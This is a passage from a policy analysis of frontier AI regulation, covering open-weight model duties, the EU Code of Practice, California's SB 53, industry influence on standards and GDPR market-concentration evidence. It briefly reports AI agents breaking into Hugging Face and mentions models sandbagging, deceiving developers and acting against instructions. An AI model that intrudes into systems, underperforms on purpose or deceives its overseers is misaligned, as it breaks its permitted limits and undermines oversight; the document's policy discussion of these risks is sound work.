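Most of this work has to happen before release. Alder could remove dangerous material from the training data, though a user with the right documents could still teach the model some of it. Alder could also fine-tune the model for harmful purposes itself and test the result. OpenAI did this in biology and cybersecurity before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and concluded that even the altered model did not reach its High threshold. If Alder finds a flaw after release, it can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the flawed one.

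Alder would have to protect its weights from theft only until it published them. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, and the Code's security duty also ends when the weights become available for download. Alder would still have to protect any versions it did not release, such as a helpful-only one.

The Code also exempts a closed model from the security duty if a more capable model is already available for download. This is reasonable, because a thief could download the better model instead. It also means that one company's open release can reduce other companies' security obligations.

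Withdrawing a model is even less practical. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market. Alder could delete its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. The best preparation is a staged release. Alder would offer the model only through its own servers for some months, then publish the weights once it had seen how people use and attack the model.

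SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A 2025 draft of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version of SB 53 contains neither requirement.

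After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American lawmakers revived the idea of a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down their models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For open-weight models, such a switch could stop only the copies on the developer's own servers.

### Should irreversible release require more testing?

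Supporters of open models argue that legislators wrote these duties with closed online services in mind. A company that keeps its weights private can easily monitor every use or recall a model, but this is close to impossible once the weights are released. If regulators read such duties strictly, they would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold, even though legislators never voted for a ban.

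Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A closed developer that misses a danger can correct its mistake, so an open-weight developer should test more before release. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much more. Suppose that testing misses a dangerous ability in one model out of 20, that a closed developer notices and fixes the problem after 30 days, and that a downloaded model stays useful to attackers for two years. The expected exposure is then

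- closed model: 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days
- open model: 0.05 × 730 = 36.5 days.

To bring its expected exposure down to 1.5 days, the open-weight developer would have to miss dangerous abilities in no more than about one model in 490. Few tests are precise enough to establish a miss rate that low. The calculation is unfair to open models in some ways, since it assumes that the closed developer notices its mistake, and it leaves out any benefit to people who use the open model for defence. But those assumptions would have to be badly wrong to close the gap between the two developers.

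How much danger a release adds also depends on what the model is compared with. An open-weight developer can reasonably argue that its release adds little danger if people can already download a similar model. SB 53 limits this argument by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Alder could therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot. Without this limit, each developer could justify its release by citing the previous one, and many small increases could add up to a much greater overall danger.

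Open weights make outside testing easier. An evaluator can study the model for as long as necessary, inspect its activations and publish the results without the developer's permission. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, a limit that no developer could impose on people who have the weights. The Commission would not need to demand access either, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would do the testing had only 36 staff when enforcement began. However, most of this testing happens after release, when evaluators can warn people about a dangerous model but the developer can no longer recall it.

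Supporters of open models therefore have a strong objection to duties such as recall and monitoring, but a weak one to testing. An open-weight developer can test as thoroughly before release as a closed one, and has more reason to.

### What the developers did

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. These objections would also apply to closed models. However, Huxiu lists Meta among the roughly 190 organisations that signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content.

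Mistral did sign, as did several smaller companies known for open models, including Pleias and Black Forest Labs. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models) and Xiaomi are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

The Future of Life Institute has graded five of these companies. The grades cover each company as a whole, including any closed models:

| Developer | Signed the Code | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
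|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | D | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba | No | D− | D− | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | F |

Signing the Code doesn't predict a good grade. Meta refused to sign and did best, while Mistral signed and failed. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, or the safety chapter may not apply to any of its models, but in either case it has made little documentation public.

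Meta's new framework describes in more detail how it identifies risks and how they could lead to harm. The institute's reviewers praised this but found the framework inadequate on chemical and biological weapons, and said that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds. Meta had also run more internal and external tests than before, though none for harmful manipulation. Because Meta is outside the Code, this omission is some evidence that the Code leads companies to test for manipulation. The evidence is weak, since Meta's duties under the Act itself may still cover that risk, and Meta may have had other reasons for not running such a test.

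The risk assessment grades are the best guide to what accompanied the companies' models, because they cover tests each company ran on its current flagship, not promises. The institute found little or nothing to assess at Mistral and the three Chinese companies. Z.ai and Alibaba had dedicated safety teams, which raised their framework grades slightly. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, and reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions.

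The institute thought that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected China's regulations. China's testing standard mainly covers what a chatbot says and does not require a framework for catastrophic risks, which would help explain the grades. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

Moonshot and Xiaomi were not in the index, nor among the developers whose published frameworks METR compared in December 2025.

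The overall grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell as European enforcement approached, but this does not show that they had become less careful, because the institute had added two subjects, safety incidents and military use, and its experts grade partly by judgment. Its evidence also predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so the grades do not measure how developers responded to enforcement.

### Developers without a European office

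The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Uploading a model to a public site where Europeans can download it counts as doing so, even if the model is free. In that case, the developer is responsible, not the site.

A developer can also become responsible without itself offering the model in the EU. If a company outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the original developer as having put the model on the market. The developer can avoid this only by clearly excluding the EU.

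The Commission can contact a foreign developer through its representative in the EU, but open-source developers do not need a representative unless they have a systemic-risk model. A small foreign group that publishes an open-source model without systemic risk may therefore have nobody in Europe who can answer for it, even though the group must still publish a training-data summary.

The AI Office has tried to reach Chinese companies anyway. Several received its first requests for information, which were binding, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which did not name the companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 others had received questions about copyright and training data. (Her figures suggest that the "more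 than 30" companies include both groups, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives that number for the second group alone.) Copyright and training data are the two subjects on which open-source developers are never exempt, so an open licence was no reason to ignore those questions.

The Commission can send requests to a company with no office, staff or bank account in Europe, but it might struggle to collect a fine from one. It could order the company to withdraw the model, but European users would keep their copies. The Commission has more influence over developers that want European customers. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, according to Huxiu. Alibaba could lose that sort of business if European companies came to see its models as a legal risk.

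Strict enforcement would also have drawbacks for Europe. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which briefly made the model unavailable worldwide. Huxiu argues that this pushed European companies towards Chinese models they can run on their own computers, and that price also attracted them. Floxy, an Estonian company, reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. The Commission might hesitate to remove models that European companies now depend on, though this has not yet been tested.

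Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers also face pressure from their own government, because signing European codes and expanding in Europe could lead China to restrict the export of advanced model weights. If so, they may be staying away from the Code more to avoid attention at home than because of its contents. None of the major Chinese model developers signed the code on labelling either, which fits this explanation but also the simpler one that they saw little benefit in signing.

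Some developers have withheld open-weight models from the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they may use other companies' products that contain the model. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models also excludes the EU.

The Code cannot have caused Meta's decision to keep its models that handle both images and text out of the EU, because Meta announced that decision in July 2024, a year before the Code was final. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main concern at the time was whether European privacy law let it train on users' data. The AI Act may have given developers another reason to exclude Europe.

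A licence that excludes Europe does little to keep a model out, because anyone can still copy the files. It mainly shifts responsibility to companies that sell products containing the model in the EU, such as the hypothetical company Birch. Such a company probably could not claim the open-source exemption, because a licence with that exclusion is not free and open.

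## Who writes the standards that the rules rely on?

Much of what the rules require depends on standards outside their text. The Code requires developers to follow the "state of the art" but doesn't list the tests this involves. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". The largest AI companies have considerable influence over what these phrases will mean, although independent experts drafted the Code and included duties that companies opposed. Industry had more success opposing duties in California and New York, where legislators removed several before settling the final text.

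### How employers came to define equal opportunity

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating but gave them little guidance on how to show that they had complied. Employers responded with visible measures, such as written anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaints procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits. Judges increasingly accepted them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without checking whether they prevented discrimination.

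Edelman called this "legal endogeneity". In her account, part of a law's meaning came from inside the organisations it regulated, because judges took their idea of compliance from what employers already did. This goes further than decoupling, in which an employer might ignore its own complaints procedure. Legal endogeneity occurs only when a court sees the procedure and concludes that the employer has complied.

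The process needs a vague law, organisations that respond with visible practices, professionals who spread those practices, and a judge or regulator who accepts them. AI regulation already has the first three. The fourth is hard to observe because European enforcement has barely begun and mostly concerns confidential documents.

The employers Edelman studied had to wait for judges to accept their policies as evidence of compliance. California's legislature skipped that step in SB 53, which makes a developer's own framework the standard that the attorney general enforces.

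### What "state of the art" means

The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art". Best practice is what is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and reduce that risk at a given time. State of the art goes beyond this, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Signatories must keep their safety framework at the state of the art. They will often have to use state-of-the-art methods too, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office can ask them to justify their choice.

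Very few companies determine what counts as best practice under this definition. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have the safety duties. For Alder, the invented developer, perhaps a dozen competitors determine whether its biology tests are best practice. A method that academics and government institutes consider excellent does not qualify until those companies accept it.

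The definition of "state of the art" is more open, since a university or a non-profit can work at the forefront of research. But the best-resourced laboratories have a large advantage because they have the most capable models, full access to those models' internals and enough computing power for long experiments. If one of them invented and published a reliable way to detect sandbagging from a model's activations, Alder would have to adopt the method or be ready to explain to the AI Office why its older one was good enough, even though no one had amended the Code.

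This is often desirable because a fixed list of tests from July 2025 would have included some that OpenAI has since retired as too easy. Developers may also replace a method with a more efficient one if they can show that the result is at least as safe. The drafters wanted such improvements to spread.

The standard could also fall. OpenAI gave Apollo Research much less time with GPT-6 Astra than the Code suggests. If every leading developer did the same, each could cite the others as evidence that a short test was accepted practice. The AI Office could reasonably reply that a common practice isn't necessarily a good one, and that a practice qualifies under the glossary only if developers accept it as the *best* one. But the Office would have to be willing to contradict the whole industry.

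SB 53 puts less pressure on developers to follow industry standards. It requires large developers to describe how they approach industry-consensus best practices, but not to adopt any particular one. The law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

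### Where developers can agree on methods

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for an industry consensus to form. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its technical reports cover subjects such as capability tests and the thresholds in safety frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law should require more detail about tests, and supported this by pointing out that members share information through the forum.

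The Code gives developers further reasons to cooperate because it encourages shared test methods and allows joint forecasts. A report that all the forum's members approved would be useful evidence of what is "accepted amongst providers". In California, a developer could cite the same report as an industry consensus.

The forum could become an important source of legal standards, but there is little evidence that it is one yet. Neither the Code's definition nor SB 53 mentions the forum, and no regulator appears to have publicly accepted one of its reports as proof of compliance. METR and the British and American government institutes also publish or develop testing methods.

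### Drafting the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which began in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment at plenary sessions and workshops (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The experts issued a second draft in December and a third in March. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they asked for further comments through a survey, working group meetings, and workshops with model developers. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the 2 May deadline.

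The workshops for developers caused the main dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl. According to its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but only model developers could attend these workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, which made up less than 4% of the approved organisations but nearly half of those at the workshops.

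The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where participants voted for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. Participants told the campaigners that they never received minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

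Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

A better defence of the arrangement is that someone drafting a rule about dangerous-capability evaluations needs to ask the people who run them what is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said one could see the process as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive, though they thought its speed and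 the technical knowledge it demanded kept people out.

Access to the text late in the process may have mattered more than access to workshops. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* states that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. A company that has seen the latest version can object to specific sentences and propose replacements, while everyone else can comment only on an older draft.

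The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. One consultant, the French firm Wavestone, had helped companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award. The second belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the third was a think tank whose paying members included large technology companies.

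According to people who dealt with them, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This gave them some opportunity to influence the drafters, but the campaigners gave no example of a summary that favoured a client. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties could be politically problematic but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

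### What changed between drafts

The changes to the text are better evidence of influence than the seating arrangements. Corporate Europe Observatory identified several between the second and third drafts, all of them in the developers' favour:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
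| Copyright in datasets from other companies | Developers carry out "due diligence" | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Copyright-infringing use of a model | Prohibited | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination, which suggests they coordinated or copied from a common source. The drafters made the change, but they also had a legal reason for it. The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate too.

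The final Code partly reversed that change. Discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but it is among the examples they must draw on when they look for other systemic risks.

Authors and publishers, who wanted to find out whether developers had trained on their work, lost on copyright. The companies seem to have fought hardest on this issue. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the campaigners that industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The companies' success on copyright therefore doesn't show that they were as successful on safety testing.

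A dispute about energy consumption shows how hard it is, even for an elected politician, to change one part of the Code after it is written. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman, which has opened an inquiry, the European Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is.

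The companies' main bargaining power was that they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative said the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters had to make enough concessions to get them to sign. The American government added to the pressure with a letter criticising the draft.

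When the final version of the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, invited developers to sign it, assuring them that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Google signed, but Meta still refused, so the drafters had not conceded everything Meta wanted.

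### Who interprets the Code now

The text of the Code has been final since July 2025, but guidance can still change what it means. The drafters recommended a review about every two years, with continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. Whoever contributes to that guidance can affect what developers must do without changing the text.

Signatories have a taskforce where they can discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. Any shared understanding they reach there is likely to affect enforcement, because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that didn't sign, such as Meta, and the organisations that complained about the developers' workshops have reason to worry that they will again hear about decisions late.

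The Commission has also sought help from outside the industry. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) considers how developers should divide responsibility for systemic risk. The Code separates four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The report interprets these duties from the Code's wording, context and purpose, and notes how they reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist.

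The checklist does not depend on what AI developers already do, which makes it close to the opposite of legal endogeneity. Governance suits this approach because Stelling and colleagues found most companies weak in it, and the industry's own habits would have been a poor guide. There may be less to borrow for testing whether a model can deceive its developer, because nuclear operators have no equivalent test.

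#### The European standards committee

Harmonised standards are the other way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, through their joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 committee members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total, while 9% represented civil society organisations.

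Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four representatives each. Microsoft's staff regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. A multinational company can take part in several national committees at once, which a small charity can rarely afford to do. Several people told the campaigners that experts who had seemed unconnected when they supported the same point later turned out to work for the same large company.

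These figures show who took part in the committees but not what they wrote. Standards committees rely on people with technical knowledge, most of whom work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, so established technology companies may have more influence over the standards than the laboratories whose safety frameworks the Code resembles.

JTC 21 has so far mattered mainly for high-risk systems, and its work is late, as the EU acknowledged in its amendments of July 2026. For the most capable models, the Code remains the main official route to compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory expects the Code to shape later standards. If it does, a concession that a developer won in 2025 could remain in a standard after the Code is no longer important.

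The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has questioned how well the Commission supervises this work. In a letter of 26 September 2025, she asked about the Commission's role in monitoring the standards and requested documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later described the inquiry as ongoing.

### What American legislators kept and dropped

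The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for governing advanced AI. Six were state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The resulting paper, *Toward a Federal Framework*, found that all nine include a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These are the parts that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily.

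Among the state bills, the most demanding failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The versions of SB 53 and RAISE that first gained support were also stricter than the final laws:

| Law | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
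| SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| SB 53 | Attorney general can adjust which developers the law covers | Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature |
| SB 53 | Developers publish information on risk assessments for internal models | Developers give the state confidential summaries |
| SB 53 | Developers report some incidents that have not caused harm | Developers report those incidents only if they cause harm |
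| RAISE | Mandatory outside evaluation | Developers disclose whether they used it |
| RAISE | Ban on deploying models that pose too high a risk | No ban |
| RAISE | Protection for whistleblowers | No such protection |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these changes to SB 53 among those that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The change on incidents introduced a requirement of actual harm, which soon helped to keep the Hugging Face break-in outside California's reporting duty.

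The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 is a good test of influence because experts and industry wanted different things. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group emphasised both transparency and independent evaluation. Legislators added the audits to SB 53 in July 2025, shortly after the report appeared. In September they removed the audits but kept the transparency duties, which many leading companies already met.

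Industry did not get everything it asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to sending the state a summary of internal risks every three months. The final law has no such grace period and still requires the summaries, though developers may propose another reasonable schedule.

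The industry was also divided. The trade associations criticised SB 53 for exempting small developers with dangerous models, and the experts' report had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. Legislators nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic welcomed the exemption for smaller companies but wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Three days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, legislators had published amendments removing the attorney general's power to update the law's scope.

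#### Why the state laws resemble one another

CSIS attributes the similarity between European and American rules to "coevolution", because many of the same people and organisations worked on several of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views in most of these debates.

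Governments helped shape the standards as well as copying what companies did. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, comes from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. This history also fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional norms, since experts took similar ideas from one government to the next. But the coevolution of company practices and government rules doesn't explain why the bills mostly became weaker as they advanced.

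Once California had settled on a version that attracted less opposition, legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards it. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect" as the explanation. Legislators who copy an existing law can say that companies already comply with it, but they have to defend any duty they add from the beginning. Concessions that opponents won in California could therefore spread to states where those opponents had lobbied much less.

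The effect has limits, since Illinois borrowed California's thresholds but still required outside audits. Michigan's bill also includes audits, but CSIS warns that legislators might remove or soften them. In Congress, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 used the same core duties as the state laws and included a system of independent verification organisations, which Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted.

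### The companies' own proposals

Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework in 2025 as a recommendation for legislators, who were then debating the state bills. Like SB 53, it covers only the largest developers and focuses on disclosure. CSIS considers it and the Seoul commitments the two lightest of the nine frameworks. It is the only one of the nine without security measures, such as protections for model weights, which CSIS finds surprising.

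SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal but demands more. The resemblance is weak evidence that legislators copied the proposal, because they could also have drawn on other sources, including the existing policies of Anthropic and its competitors. It does mean that Anthropic could support the law without accepting an approach very different from its own.

OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, five days after its compliance framework for SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed the proposal provision by provision. OpenAI wants Congress to write the main elements of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and then pre-empt state laws. If Congress did so, rules that OpenAI was already preparing to follow would become the national standard, and states could no longer add stricter ones.

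OpenAI also proposed duties that California does not impose. Developers would need an evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, before releasing a model. They would also undergo outside audits and face liability for severe harm. OpenAI would have had no reason to suggest these duties if it only wanted to preserve California's SB 53.

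The evaluations are weaker than they first appear. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. It would also work with the companies whose models it tested to develop the methods for measuring the most serious risks. There is a practical case for this, because the companies know their models best and there are no agreed methods for testing loss of control. But it would also give the companies a direct role in defining the standard they have to meet.

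The Institute for Security and Technology is more concerned that developers might for a time have neither working state rules nor a working federal system. Congress can override state laws on the day a federal act takes effect, but CAISI could need years to develop the tests and build up a supply of qualified assessors.

Anthropic gave a very different answer eight days later, proposing rules modeled on how America's Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models would have to pass tests, and the government could block or reverse a deployment. This goes well beyond Anthropic's 2025 proposal and beyond anything in SB 53. The two companies now disagree on whether a regulator should be able to stop a release, so there is no single industry position for Congress to adopt. Whether such rules would help the companies that propose them against smaller rivals is a separate question.

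### How much control do the companies have?

Two facts suggest that the largest laboratories did not simply write their own rules. OpenAI acknowledges that METR, a non-profit, came up with the original idea of responsible scaling policies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter used its publication to call for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, neither of which would make things easier for developers.

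Companies adopted METR's general structure but chose their own thresholds, so the fact that the idea came from METR is weak evidence about who controls its contents.

The industry's complaints are more persuasive. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that the draft risked creating "overly prescriptive" and possibly dangerous rules, and complained that "members of civil society" led the working groups. Meta refused to sign even though this meant closer attention from the AI Office, which suggests that some of the objections were sincere, although companies often object to rules they can live with in the hope of getting milder ones.

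Outside evaluation is the clearest example of a requirement that companies opposed but failed to remove. The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models, and industry argued that the Code went beyond the Act by normally requiring outside evaluators. According to CSIS, Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived in a somewhat narrower form. Two months later, California's legislators gave in to the same argument about outside evaluators.

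## Does conformity strengthen the largest developers?

Critics of frontier AI rules often claim both that the rules protect the largest developers' market share and that they entrench those developers' influence over what counts as safe. The market share claim has little support so far for frontier models, because training one costs far more than complying with the rules, and most small companies are exempt. The claim about influence is more plausible, but the case for it rests mainly on the wording of rules and proposals, since regulators have hardly applied them yet.

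A large developer can have influence over safety standards or a commercial advantage without having both. Suppose every developer adopted OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons at no cost. OpenAI would have great influence over safety standards, but it could still lose half its customers to a cheaper rival that used the same thresholds. A standard copied from OpenAI therefore wouldn't show that its rivals are losing sales. Or suppose a regulator wrote expensive tests without consulting the industry. Small companies might give up and leave the market to a few large ones that had no say in the tests, so a drop in the number of developers wouldn't show that the survivors control the standards.

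### How a rule can protect market share

The simplest argument is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If this matters in practice, the smallest companies a rule covers should leave the market first, and fewer new ones should enter. Some companies might also stay just below the threshold where the duties begin.

A large company might also support a rule because it hurts competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with selling below cost to drive competitors out. Selling below cost loses money now in the hope of profits later, while raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage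 agreement, which raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for dominant ones that relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant company and a "fringe" of small competitors. When the fringe's costs rise, it sells less at any given price, so the dominant company can charge more without losing sales. The strategy pays if this price increase is larger than the increase in the dominant company's own average cost. In the model, that means

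ΔAC < ΔMC × (1 − σ) × s / ((1 − σ) × s + e)

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of supplying one more unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities s and e are the percentage changes in the quantity the fringe supplies and the quantity customers demand, respectively, when the price changes by 1%.

If the dominant company has 60% of the market, s is 2 and e is 1, the fraction is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds €1 to the fringe's cost per unit then benefits the dominant company as long as it adds less than 44 cents to that company's cost per unit. If customers are more sensitive to price and e is 3, the limit falls to about 21 cents.

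This formula fits safety documents poorly. Writing a framework doesn't make it more expensive to answer the next customer's question, so ΔMC is close to zero. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs. Fixed costs help a dominant company mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging newcomers, which Salop and Scheffman also considered. The theory therefore predicts that safety paperwork will affect the number of developers much more than the prices the remaining ones charge.

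A company also gains an advantage if its existing practice becomes the rule, because it has already done most of the work needed to comply. Anthropic says SB 53 formalised what it already did. The law would put other large developers that had done less, such as xAI, at a disadvantage. Companies that already comply would probably support such a rule, and other large companies would probably resist it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and Meta's refusal to sign the Code fit this pattern, but a sincere disagreement between the two companies about regulation would also explain them.

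### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The closest measured precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted.

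They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Four companies with 25% each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

| | Before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vendors per website | 14.5 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
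| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped vendors but tended to keep the big ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by about 6%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or seemed more likely to comply with the law. A large company can gain from a rule even if no competitor goes out of business, because cautious customers choose it. A bank buying an AI model could favor a large developer for the same reasons.

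About three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within a couple of days of the deadline, which is strong evidence that the law had an effect. The recovery is harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, gives the same main figures for the first week.

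*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect but has a more serious problem. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019, and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and reduced the rate at which new ones appeared by 47.2%. Using an economic model, it estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. The study was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

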